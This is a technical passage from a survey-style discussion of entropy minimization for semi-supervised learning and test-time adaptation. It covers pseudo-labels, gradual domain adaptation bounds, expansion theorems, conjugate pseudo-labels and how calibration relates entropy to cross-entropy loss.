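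Grandvalet and Bengio proved that entropy minimization and the transductive machine agree in one limit. Their result applies to a linear two-class classifier whose weight vector has length at most $B$, and it assumes that a flat boundary can separate the labeled examples. As $B$ grows, the boundary that maximizes $C(\theta)$ approaches the one with the widest margin over labeled and unlabeled points together. This happens because entropy shrinks almost exponentially as the logit grows. It is about 0.0005 nats at a logit of 10 and over ten thousand times smaller at 20. Once the weights are large, the points nearest the boundary account for nearly all the remaining entropy, so reducing it much further requires moving the boundary away from them.

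The theorem concerns the best possible value of $C(\theta)$, which gradient descent may not reach because the entropy term creates local optima. In the 2006 book, Grandvalet and Bengio recommend raising $\lambda$ gradually from zero to avoid poor local optima. The theorem also requires labeled examples of both classes. Without them, the boundary could move off to one side, as in the six-point example, and the margin could grow without limit.

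### Pseudo-labels and the claim of equivalence

Self-training, in which a classifier labels its own training data, is a much older idea that Chapelle and colleagues trace back to 1965. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) adapted it to neural networks. At every training step, the network assigns each unlabeled image to its most probable class and trains on that class as if it were the true label. These pseudo-labels have zero weight in the loss for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), and their weight then rises slowly, so that the network learns from real labels before it learns from its own predictions.

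On the MNIST digits, this lowered the error from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 labeled images, and from 8.6% to 5.0% with 600. With 3,000 labels the error fell less, from 3.7% to 2.8%. A transductive support vector machine had errors of 16.8%, 6.2% and 3.5% with the same numbers of labels.

Lee describes training on pseudo-labels as "in effect equivalent to Entropy Regularization". He argues that it pushes each prediction toward full confidence in one class, where entropy is zero. With 600 labels, he found that pseudo-labels reduced entropy from 0.035 to 0.007 on the unlabeled images and from 0.032 to 0.011 on the test images.

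These measurements show that pseudo-labels reduce entropy, but so do many other losses, and the pseudo-label loss is a different function from entropy. For a softmax classifier, the pseudo-label loss is $-\log p_{\text{top}}$. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.36 nats, while the entropy is 0.80. Dividing the remaining 0.3 differently among the other classes changes the entropy but not the pseudo-label loss. Their gradients differ most for uncertain predictions, since a prediction tied between two classes gives no entropy gradient but a strong pseudo-label gradient once it is assigned a hard label.

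Lee's own network departs further from entropy minimization because it has a separate sigmoid output for each class instead of a softmax. If the highest output is 0.4, training on the pseudo-label pushes it toward 1, whereas minimizing its binary entropy would push it toward 0.

Grandvalet and Bengio had earlier described self-training as the special case $\lambda = 1$ of their criterion, which is inexact for hard labels for the same reason. Both methods favor confident predictions and decision boundaries where data is sparse, so Lee's results are reasonable evidence that this preference helps when some labels are available, but they don't show that the two losses would produce the same outcome.

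### The two moons

The smoothness condition is a practical problem for neural networks because they are so flexible. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents separated by a clear gap, with only a few points labeled. A small network with three hidden layers of ten units each should have been able to follow the gap, but entropy minimization produced a boundary that cut through the unlabeled points.

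Oliver and colleagues explain that a boundary can bend around each unlabeled point and still have a low loss if the network is very confident on either side. Grandvalet and Bengio's penalty was meant to prevent this failure. The cluster assumption holds perfectly on the two moons, so the failure comes from the model's flexibility. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) gives a similar account, in which a large network lowers its entropy simply by outputting large logits. It concludes that entropy minimization alone is not competitive with other semi-supervised methods, but contributes to very good results when combined with them.

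Oliver and colleagues measured one such combination, in which virtual adversarial training produced most of the improvement and entropy minimization added a little. Virtual adversarial training makes a network's prediction stable under the tiny change to an input that would alter it most, which discourages abrupt changes in the prediction near the data. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, it lowered the error from 20.3% to 13.9%, and adding entropy minimization lowered it to 13.1%. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the error fell from 12.8% to 5.6%, and then to 5.4% with entropy minimization.

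In another experiment, they trained networks to recognize six kinds of animal and let some of the unlabeled images come from other classes, such as vehicles. With enough of these images, semi-supervised training could do worse than training on the labeled images alone, even though its loss still included the labeled images.

### What changes when the labels are gone

Test-time entropy minimization keeps the second sum in $C(\theta)$ and drops the first. The six-point example shows how much the first sum can matter. After all the points had moved 1.6 to the right, minimizing entropy alone moved the boundary $b$ left from 0, away from the correct gap between 1.8 and 3.6. Suppose instead that we know the labels of the negative at 0.6 and the positive at 3.6. These two points contribute their cross-entropy loss, and the other four still contribute their entropy, with $\lambda = 1$. The initial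 gradient changes from +1.03 to −0.95, so the first update, with step size 1, moves $b$ to 0.95. The boundary then moves slowly past the next two negatives and settles at about 2.67, in the correct gap.

Labels also penalize collapse in a whole network. If a model has collapsed to predicting "dog" for every image and gives "cat" a probability of 0.001, each labeled cat adds 6.9 nats to the loss. At test time there are no labels, so this penalty is gone. The only remaining label information is in the initial weights, and the entropy loss has no term that keeps the model close to them. Whether those weights are a good enough starting point depends on the shift.

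Without labels, $\lambda$ also no longer balances two terms and only rescales the gradient. Cross-validation needs labels too, so it can no longer set $\lambda$ to zero when the clusters do not match the classes, as it did for the clouds with a boundary through the middle.

Oliver and colleagues recommend semi-supervised learning when the labeled examples are a random sample from the same pool as the unlabeled ones, a condition that distribution shift violates.

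## What must the shifted data look like for this to work?

For entropy minimization to work without labels, the shifted inputs must still form clusters that match the classes, with few inputs between clusters. The initial classifier must also place most of each cluster on the correct side of its decision boundary. This second condition depends on the model as well as the data.

### Each condition can hold without the other

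The six points that moved by 1.6 kept their gap, but the model started with all of them on one side of its boundary and never recovered. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove that training on hard pseudo-labels can fail in the same way. In their example, a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly both before and after the shift. The source classifier has zero loss on the source data but misclassifies every target input, and it still does after training on its own target predictions.

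Suppose instead that the inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the true boundary is at 0, and the model's boundary $b$ is at 0.1. The model misclassifies only 2.5% of the inputs, but the data has no gap where $b$ could settle. Since the right end of the data is slightly closer to $b$ than the left end, moving $b$ to the right leaves fewer inputs near the boundary, which lowers the average entropy. Descent moves $b$ past the right end, where the model classifies every input as negative and is wrong half the time.

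The data can also form clusters that don't match the classes, as in Grandvalet and Bengio's example, where the class boundary splits each of two clouds down the middle. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where entropy minimization can fail even though most inputs lie far from the boundary and the model classifies them correctly. The model is so confident about these inputs that they produce almost no gradient. A small isolated group close to the boundary therefore determines most of the update, and it can make the model rely more on a feature unrelated to the label. It helps if confidence varies continuously within a cluster, because some correctly classified inputs then still produce a gradient.

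### How far the data can move in one step

Kumar and colleagues turn the two conditions into a bound for data that shifts gradually. They use the ramp loss and linear classifiers with a score $w\cdot x + b$, where the length of $w$ is at most $R$. The loss is 1 for an input on the wrong side of the boundary. On the correct side, it falls linearly as the magnitude of the score rises, reaching 0 at a magnitude of 1. An input with that score is at least $1/R$ from the boundary, so training favors a margin of at least $1/R$.

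They measure the shift by the Wasserstein-infinity distance $\rho$. To compute it, one matches each class's old distribution to its new one in the way that makes the longest move as short as possible, and $\rho$ is the length of that move. The theorem requires

$$\rho < \frac{1}{R}$$

so no input may move as far as the margin. It also assumes that the class proportions stay the same and that some classifier of this kind has a low loss $\alpha^*$ on the shifted data, which is a version of the cluster condition.

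The margin matters because a move of length $\rho$ changes an input's score by at most $\rho R$. An input that ends up on the wrong side must have started with a score of at most $\rho R$, and therefore with a loss of at least $1-\rho R$. If the average loss before the shift was $L_{\text{old}}$, at most a fraction $L_{\text{old}}/(1-\rho R)$ of the inputs can now be on the wrong side and receive wrong pseudo-labels. These errors enter the bound twice, because they can make the best classifier look worse than it is and a bad one look better. With unlimited unlabeled data, the new classifier's loss satisfies

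$$L_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^*$$

With $n$ unlabeled inputs, the bound has a further term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

If the inputs move by half the margin, the factor is 4, so a loss of 1% can become 4% plus $\alpha^*$. Over $T$ steps, the bound multiplies the initial loss by the factor raised to the power $T+1$. A source loss of 0.1% then gives a bound of 25.6% after three steps of this size. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of shifts along which the loss does grow exponentially, doubling every two steps until it reaches one half. But if the classes stay perfectly separable and unlabeled data is unlimited, a classifier that starts with zero loss stays at zero loss.

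Entropy minimization can also benefit when the data shifts in small steps. If the six points move by 0.8 twice instead of by 1.6 at once, and $b$ settles after each move, $b$ stays in the correct gap.

### Gradual and direct self-training

Kumar and colleagues compared gradual adaptation with direct adaptation on three datasets. The first has two synthetic Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions. The second has MNIST digits that are upright or nearly upright in the source and rotated by 55 to 60 degrees in the target. The third, Portraits, has American high school photographs, which the model classifies by gender. The source photographs date from 1905 to 1935 and the target photographs from 1969 to 1973. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

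| Method | Gaussian | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, unadapted | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on target data only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data at once | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

On the rotated digits, direct self-training gained about one point and gradual self-training gained 56. Both were tested on the same target images, so the classes must have remained distinguishable, and direct adaptation lacked a good enough starting point. On Portraits, the gain is smaller, and direct adaptation also had fewer unlabeled images. Self-training on all the unlabeled images at once is a fairer comparison because it used the same photographs as the gradual method. It was 4.9 points less accurate than the gradual method.

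Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the distance that individual inputs move is what matters. Instead of rotating the digits gradually, they replaced upright digits with fully rotated ones, 5% at a time. Each dataset differed only slightly in composition from the previous one, but the new images were rotated by about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, against 33.0% for direct self-training. This is good evidence for the distance condition, and it means that slowly changing the mix of inputs doesn't necessarily produce a gradual shift.

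The limit $R$ on the weights also matters. Without it, a model can fit its own pseudo-labels by scaling up its weights, without changing any of its decisions. When Kumar and colleagues turned off regularization in the network for the rotated digits, accuracy after gradual self-training fell from 83.8% to 45.8%.

In practice, a moderately large number of steps often works better than the exponential bound suggests. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that grows only linearly with the number of steps:

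$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the source error, $\varepsilon_T$ is the target error after $T$ steps, and $\Delta$ is the average distance between consecutive distributions. The distance between two distributions can be the average distance that inputs move instead of the longest, so a few outliers no longer make it large. The product $T\Delta$ is the length of the path from source to target, which suggests choosing intermediate data that lie along a short path.

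However, this bound cannot show that adaptation helps. The same paper proves that any fixed classifier's error changes by at most a constant times the distance between two distributions. The direct distance from source to target is never longer than the path, so the unadapted model already has a guarantee of the same form. The linear bound limits how much gradual self-training can hurt, but only the experiments provide evidence that it improves accuracy.

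### How neighbors outvote a wrong label

Both of these bounds describe a shift by how far it moves the data. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, instead consider how the inputs of each class connect to one another in the target data. They call two inputs neighbors if small changes, such as a slight perturbation or a standard image augmentation, can turn both into the same input. A class satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion if every group $V$ that makes up at most a fraction $a$ of the class has a neighborhood at least $c$ times as large:

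$$P(\mathcal N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P(V),\,1\}$$

The neighborhood $\mathcal N(V)$ includes $V$ itself. If $c$ is well above 1, a small group of mislabeled inputs cannot be isolated from the rest of its class.

In an invented example, ten equally likely photographs of dogs form a ring, and each is a neighbor of the three on either side. Counting the photographs themselves, one photograph has a neighborhood of seven and two adjacent photographs have a neighborhood of eight, so groups of up to two expand by a factor of at least 4.

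Now suppose the initial classifier labels two adjacent photographs "cat" and the other eight "dog". A new classifier should agree with these pseudo-labels but also give consistent predictions, meaning that small changes to a photograph should not change its class. Two neighbors with different labels cannot both be consistent, because small changes can turn them into the same image. In the objective that Wei and colleagues analyze, with $c=4$ and a constant left out, the cost is

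$$\tfrac{5}{3}\,(\text{share of pseudo-labels changed}) + \tfrac{8}{3}\,(\text{share of inconsistent inputs})$$

The table compares several ways to label the ring. It also includes a second case, in which the initial classifier mislabels seven adjacent photographs.

| Initial labels | New labels | Labels changed | Fewest inconsistent inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dog, 2 cat | unchanged | 0 | 2 | 0.53 |
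| 8 dog, 2 cat | one corrected | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 8 dog, 2 cat | all dog | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 8 dog, 2 cat | all cat | 8 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 3 dog, 7 cat | unchanged | 0 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 3 dog, 7 cat | all dog | 7 | 0 | 1.17 |
| 3 dog, 7 cat | all cat | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |

If two of the ten labels are wrong, the smallest change that makes the labels agree is to correct both. If seven are wrong, the smallest change is to overwrite the three correct ones, which raises the error from 70% to 100%. The photographs and their connections are the same in both cases, so good cluster structure makes the outcome worse when most of a cluster starts with the wrong label.

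The theorem rules out the second case by requiring that the initial classifier mislabel less than a third of every class. It also requires $c$ to be above 3 for groups up to the size of the largest mislabeled share. Finally, the classes must be separated, in the sense that small changes alter the true class for less than a fraction $\mu$ of the inputs. The classifier that minimizes the objective then satisfies

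$$\text{Err}_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}_{\text{initial}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

If every class looked like the first ring and $\mu$ were negligible, the bound would guarantee that an initial error of 20% falls to at most 13.3%. In the ring itself the error falls to zero, so the bound is fairly loose.

Initial accuracy also affects the bound because Wei and colleagues cap $c$ at one divided by the largest fraction of any class that the initial classifier mislabels. If it mislabels 20% of each class, $c$ can be at most 5, and the theorem can at best guarantee an error of 10%, half the initial error. If it mislabels 10% of each class, the theorem can guarantee an error as low as 2.2%.

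Expansion is also a weaker requirement than clustering in the usual sense. Wei and colleagues prove that it holds for Gaussian classes in many dimensions, even when two typical inputs of one class are much farther apart than the class centers are. Grouping a sample by distance would not recover such classes, but the theorem can still apply because it concerns the whole population of possible inputs, where chains of small changes can connect distant examples.

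### Connecting the target to labeled source data

A third of a class is a strict limit under a severe shift. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) remove this limit in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* by using source inputs during adaptation. They study shifts in which a class contains different subgroups, or the same subgroups in different proportions. For example, the "vehicle" class might be half cars and half motorcycles in the source but 90% motorcycles in the target.

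The theorem divides the data into components, each containing source and target inputs of a single class. On the source inputs in each component, the initial classifier must choose the correct class more often than any other class, by a margin $\gamma$. It may be wrong on every target input. The new classifier agrees with the initial one on the source inputs as closely as possible while keeping the share of inconsistent inputs in source and target together within a limit $\mu$.

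In the ring with seven wrong labels, this would mean adding source photographs of dogs that the initial classifier classifies correctly and that neighbor the target photographs. The seven wrong labels would no longer enter the objective, which uses pseudo-labels only on the source. Consistency would then spread the label "dog" from the source photographs through the rest of the component.

If groups of up to half of each component expand by a factor $c > 1$, the target error satisfies

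$$\varepsilon_T \le \max\!\left(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\right)\frac{8r\mu}{\gamma}$$

where no component may be more than $r$ times as common in the target as in the source. With $c=2$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\mu=0.001$ and $r=1$, the bound is 4.8%. The motorcycles would raise $r$ to 1.8 and the bound to 8.6%. The initial classifier's target error does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee holds even if that error is 100%.

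Test-time adaptation has no access to the source inputs, so Tent can't use this mechanism. Its initial classifier therefore needs to be mostly right on the target clusters themselves, whereas being right on the source part of each component is enough when the source inputs are available.

Cai and colleagues tested the idea on ENTITY-30, where the source and target contain different subclasses of the same broad classes. They used FixMatch, which trains a model to make the same prediction for a heavily altered version of an image as for a lightly altered one. FixMatch raised target accuracy from 56.7% to 72.6%, while the better of two methods that align the source and target feature distributions reached 64.0%. This supports label propagation only indirectly, because they did not measure expansion. They chose pretrained features they expected to place related subclasses close together.

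### Which results apply to entropy

The margin theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers hard pseudo-labels, and the expansion theorems cover methods that explicitly enforce consistency. Entropy minimization has no consistency term. It can approximate one if the network's predictions change smoothly between neighbors, but neither expansion theorem guarantees that.

Kumar and colleagues also consider two Gaussian classes and a class of losses, including binary entropy, that fall as the score moves away from zero. The initial weight vector must be within about 14 degrees of the best direction, and at each step the class centers may move by at most a quarter of their minimum distance from the midpoint. If each update then finds the lowest loss near the previous weights, the classifier stays optimal. They do not prove that gradient descent finds that minimum.

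Two other analyses do follow gradient descent. Chen and colleagues prove that minimizing a close approximation of entropy removes spurious features if the clusters are well separated and the starting classifier is decent. Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-Labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, study two Gaussian classes and only need the starting classifier to be better than random guessing. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* objects that the assumptions of Chen and colleagues, including an accurate source model, are hard to consider practical. Wang and Wibisono's much weaker starting condition partly answers this objection, but only for even simpler data.

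All three analyses use a linear model without an offset like $b$. In the two Gaussian ones, the classes are also equally common and mirror images of each other, so every possible boundary puts half the inputs on each side. Collapse cannot happen in those two analyses, which makes them a poor guide to how accurate a real network must be to avoid it.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that theorems about pseudo-labels do not automatically apply to entropy minimization. They adapted networks across six pairs of datasets of digits, traffic signs and objects. One version trained on fixed pseudo-labels from the source model. Another instead minimized entropy on the target data and the usual loss on labeled source data. Both included virtual adversarial training and another penalty that encourages robust predictions. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

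| Source to target | Source model | Pseudo-labels and consistency | Entropy and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | 35.8 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.3 | 81.4 | 28.9 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 85.4 | 97.9 | 83.2 |
| Synthetic digits to SVHN | 86.3 | 93.8 | 83.6 |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 77.8 | 93.0 | 42.8 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 67.6 |

Pseudo-labels raised accuracy on all six shifts, whereas minimizing entropy lowered it on five. A likely reason is that fixed pseudo-labels keep tying each target cluster to a class, while entropy is low for any confident assignment. When Wei and colleagues kept the pseudo-labels but minimized entropy on the examples whose pseudo-labels fitted worst, accuracy rose further on every shift. These experiments did not test Tent, which did reduce error on the shift from SVHN to MNIST.

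### Do real images meet the conditions?

Expansion is hard to check because it concerns every possible image of a class. Wei and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that generates images, so they could search for neighbors beyond any finite dataset. A classifier for ten broad classes mislabeled 6.3% of the generated images, and about 20% of the images had a mislabeled neighbor within a chosen distance. The mislabeled set therefore expanded by a factor of about 3.2, just above the required 3. After self-training with a consistency penalty, the new classifier correctly labeled 67% of the mislabeled neighbors the search had found, and was more accurate on those closest to the original image.

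That is decent evidence for the mechanism, but only a partial check of the assumption. The definition covers every sufficiently small group, and Wei and colleagues measured only one. The factor also depends on the distance they chose, which they considered reasonable because the paired images looked alike. The images were not photographs and had not been corrupted.

The condition on initial accuracy is easier to compare with known results, and ImageNet-C often fails it. Even with new normalization statistics, the model in the Tent experiments misclassified about half of the images. Whenever the overall error is above a third, at least one class must exceed the one-third limit. Minimizing entropy still reduced the error. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, pseudo-labels also helped a model adapt from MNIST to SVHN, where it was initially wrong 64% of the time. Meeting the one-third limit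 is sufficient for a guarantee, but improvement doesn't require it.

More recent theory has mostly extended these conditions to new settings. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) proves a version of the expansion theorem in which some errors count more than others, but it still needs an initial classifier with a small weighted error. *COSMOS* (2026) assumes informative pseudo-labels and well-connected classes to analyze a server that learns from the predictions of many clients. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) extends the path-length bound to graph neural networks.

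Recent experiments with entropy minimization itself are consistent with the condition on initial accuracy but do not isolate it. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that online entropy minimization tends to collapse to predicting a single class, especially under severe shift, in networks that use group or layer normalization, which do not compute statistics across a batch. A severe shift makes the initial predictions worse, but it can also blur the clusters, so either could have caused the collapse.

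## Why is entropy the natural loss for a model trained with cross-entropy?

Many functions besides entropy reward confident predictions, so it is not obvious why Tent should use this one. Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, looked for a better loss by training a small neural network to act as the loss. It takes the logits for one image and outputs a single number. They trained it by repeating two steps:

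1. The classifier takes a gradient step on unlabeled corrupted images to reduce the learned loss.
2. A supervised loss, computed from the labels of further corrupted images, measures how good the updated classifier is. Differentiating through step 1 shows how to change the loss network so that the next update helps more.

This procedure needs target labels, so Goyal and colleagues used it only to find out what a good adaptation loss looks like. Their classifier was a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the loss network on CIFAR-10-C's four validation corruptions, then used it to adapt the classifier to the 15 test corruptions.

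The learned loss gave an average error of 12.35%, against 13.14% for Tent. When the researchers varied one logit and kept the others fixed, the learned loss traced a curve very close to

$$\alpha\,H\big(\text{softmax}(h/T)\big)$$

which is the entropy at temperature $T$, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. Adapting with this fitted formula gave an error of 12.32%, so the formula lost nothing that the network had learned.

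When the source classifier was trained with a squared loss instead of cross-entropy, the same procedure produced a very different function, close to a negative quadratic in the logits. Its error was 13.48%, compared with 14.57% for entropy, and a fitted quadratic did slightly better. Changing the classifier's architecture or the supervised loss in step 2 made no such difference.

These results are good evidence that the best adaptation loss depends on the training loss, but weaker evidence that entropy is the best possible choice after cross-entropy training. The loss network received the logits of one image at a time, so it could not learn a loss that compares images or uses earlier layers. Entropy also matched the learned loss less closely when the researchers adapted a digit classifier from SVHN to USPS. The error was 22.57% with ordinary entropy, 22.22% with fitted entropy and 20.13%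 with the learned loss, so most of the learned loss's advantage over ordinary entropy came from something the fitted formula leaves out.

### Removing the label from the training loss

To explain why the adaptation loss follows the training loss, Goyal and colleagues consider losses of the form

$$L(h, y) = f(h) - y\cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the vector of logits, and $y$ is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Cross-entropy has this form because $-\log p_y = \log\sum_j e^{h_j} - h_y$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials. For logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, $f(h)$ is 2.30. The loss is therefore 2.30 if the photograph shows a fox and 1.61 if it shows a dog.

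The label appears only in the product $y\cdot h$. The derivation replaces it as follows:

1. Source training lowers the average loss over the labeled examples. If the network is over-parameterized, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit every example, it can come close to the lowest possible loss on each one separately.
2. For a label $y$, that lowest loss is $\min_h\{f(h) - y\cdot h\} = -f^*(y)$. The function $f^*(y) = \max_h\{y\cdot h - f(h)\}$ is called the convex conjugate of $f$.
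3. If $f$ is convex and differentiable, the gradient of $f(h) - y\cdot h$ is zero at the minimum, so $y = \nabla f(h)$.
4. Near the minimum, $\nabla f(h)$ can therefore stand in for the unknown label:

$$L_{\text{conj}}(h) = -f^*(\nabla f(h)) = f(h) - \nabla f(h)\cdot h$$

This last expression depends only on the model's own logits. It is the training loss with $\nabla f(h)$ in place of the label, so Goyal and colleagues call $\nabla f(h)$ the conjugate pseudo-label.

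For cross-entropy, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $h_c$ is $e^{h_c}/\sum_j e^{h_j}$. That is the softmax probability $p_c$, so the conjugate pseudo-label is the model's own prediction. Since $h_c = \log p_c + f(h)$ and the probabilities add up to 1,

$$f(h) - \sum_c p_c h_c = f(h) - \sum_c p_c\big(\log p_c + f(h)\big) = -\sum_c p_c\log p_c = H(p)$$

This is exactly the loss that Tent minimizes.

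### Squared, exponential and polynomial losses

The squared loss is $\tfrac12\lVert h-y\rVert^2 = \tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2 - y\cdot h + \tfrac12$. Apart from the constant, it has the required form with $f(h)=\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$. The gradient of this $f$ is $h$, so the raw outputs serve as the pseudo-label, and the label-free loss is

$$\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2 - h\cdot h = -\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$$

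This is the negative quadratic that the loss network found. Unlike entropy, it has no lower limit, because larger outputs always reduce it.

The same steps work if the label multiplies some function of the logits instead of the logits. For two classes labeled −1 and +1, the exponential loss on a score $z$ is $e^{-yz} = \cosh z - y\sinh z$. Setting its derivative with respect to $z$ to zero gives the pseudo-label $\tanh z$, and substituting that for $y$ gives the label-free loss $1/\cosh z$. Goyal and colleagues tested this loss on linear classifiers for Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions. Under the most severe of three shifts, adapting with $1/\cosh z$ raised accuracy, while minimizing entropy lowered it.

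*PolyLoss* (2022) introduced a family of training losses based on cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is equal to a series in the probability that the model does not give to the correct class:

$$-\log p_y = (1-p_y) + \tfrac12(1-p_y)^2 + \tfrac13(1-p_y)^3 + \dots$$

A PolyLoss changes the first few coefficients. The simplest version adds $\varepsilon(1-p_y)$ to the cross-entropy loss, which gives

$$L(h,y) = f(h) - y\cdot g(h), \qquad g(h) = h - \varepsilon(\mathbf 1 - p)$$

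where $f$ is the same as for cross-entropy, $p$ is the softmax output and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Setting the gradient with respect to $h$ to zero gives $p = (I + \varepsilon\,\text{diag}(p) - \varepsilon\,pp^\top)\,y$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\text{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal. Solving for the label gives the conjugate pseudo-label

$$\tilde y = \big(I + \varepsilon\,\text{diag}(p) - \varepsilon\,pp^\top\big)^{-1}p$$

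With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the softmax output again. With $\varepsilon = 6$, which Goyal and colleagues used for a CIFAR-10 model, a softmax output of (0.9, 0.1) gives the pseudo-label (0.69, 0.31).

The pseudo-label is less confident because PolyLoss makes the trained model more confident than the data warrant. Suppose 69% of the training examples with certain features belong to the first class. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives that class a probability of 0.69, but this PolyLoss is lowest at 0.90 because its extra term favors the majority class. The conjugate pseudo-label corrects this overconfidence, whereas the entropy of the softmax output is calculated using the uncorrected 0.90. On every benchmark that Goyal and colleagues tried, models trained with PolyLoss had a lower error when adapted with the conjugate pseudo-label than with entropy minimization.

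*Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) works in the opposite direction. It starts with a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one class has all the probability, and uses the measure's conjugate to build a training loss. If the measure is Shannon entropy, the loss is cross-entropy. This makes entropy the natural counterpart of cross-entropy in a precise mathematical sense, but the pairing doesn't involve any data, so it can't show that minimizing entropy corrects mistakes.

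### How far entropy is from the true loss

The derivation contains an equality that always holds. For any $h$ and $y$, the Fenchel-Young inequality states that

$$f(h) + f^*(y) \ge y\cdot h$$

and the two sides are equal when $y = \nabla f(h)$. The training loss computed with the conjugate pseudo-label therefore equals $-f^*(\nabla f(h))$ for any logits, including those of an untrained network. Whether it is also close to the loss on the true label is a separate matter. For cross-entropy, the difference is

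$$L(h,y) - H(p) = (p - y)\cdot h$$

The difference between the entropy and the true cross-entropy loss is small if the prediction $p$ is close enough to the true label $y$. For example, a two-class prediction of (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.325. If the first class is correct, the true loss is 0.105, so the entropy is too high by 0.220. If the second class is correct, the true loss is 2.303, so the entropy is too low by 1.978.

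For the prediction (0.99, 0.01), the entropy is 0.056 and the true loss is 0.010 if the first class is correct. Both approach zero as the correct prediction becomes more confident, but so do many other functions. The hard pseudo-label loss $-\log p_{\text{top}}$ even equals the true loss exactly when the prediction is correct. Being close to the true loss near the optimum therefore doesn't single out entropy.

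Goyal and colleagues state that their argument applies to shifted data as long as the source weights reasonably approximate the best weights for that data. This is a strong assumption when the shift is large enough to need correcting. Before adaptation, their cross-entropy models misclassified 29.5% of the images in CIFAR-10-C and 61.9% of those in ImageNet-C. For most ImageNet-C images, the model's pseudo-labels therefore gave the highest probability to a wrong class.

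Entropy also doesn't depend on which class a prediction favors. As *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) points out, two models can therefore have the same entropy on every input and give opposite answers on some of them. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how a model's probabilities relate to the correct labels.

### When entropy is right on average

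Calibration is one such assumption. A classifier is fully calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same probability vector $p$, the classes occur with exactly the frequencies in $p$. If $Y$ is the true label as a vector, this means

$$\mathbb E[Y \mid p] = p$$

The average difference between the true loss and the entropy for these inputs is then

$$\mathbb E\big[(p - Y)\cdot h \mid p\big] = \big(p - \mathbb E[Y\mid p]\big)\cdot h = 0$$

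(Inputs with the same $p$ can have different logits, but only by a constant added to every class. The constant has no effect because the entries of $p - Y$ add up to zero.) Averaging over all predictions gives

$$\mathbb E[-\log p_Y] = \mathbb E[H(p)]$$

where $p_Y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For example, if 100 images all receive the prediction (0.9, 0.1), calibration means that 90 belong to the first class and 10 to the second. Ninety losses of 0.105 and ten of 2.303 average 0.325, the same as the entropy. Entropy is wrong for every one of these images, but the errors cancel.

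The identity also follows from a decomposition that Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use to study training. If $C = \mathbb E[Y\mid p]$ contains the actual class frequencies behind a prediction, then

$$\mathbb E[-\log p_Y] = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_c C_c\log\frac{C_c}{p_c}\Big] + \mathbb E[H(C)]$$

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the refinement error, which measures how much uncertainty about the class would remain if every prediction had the right probabilities. If the model is fully calibrated, $C$ equals $p$, so the first term is zero and only the expected entropy is left.

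Calibration justifies pairing entropy with cross-entropy better than closeness to the optimum does, because it also covers uncertain predictions. The same argument works for the other training losses because each is linear in the label. The expected true loss equals the expected conjugate loss whenever the conjugate pseudo-label matches the average true label for each output. For the squared loss, this again gives $-\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$ plus a constant. In the PolyLoss example, the pseudo-label matches only if 69% of the inputs with a softmax output of (0.9, 0.1) belong to the first class.

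Many studies measure only whether the confidence in the top class matches its accuracy, but that match doesn't guarantee that the average loss equals the entropy. Suppose the model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox on a set of images, of which 70% show cats and the rest show foxes. The top class is calibrated, but the average loss is 0.94 and the entropy is 0.80.

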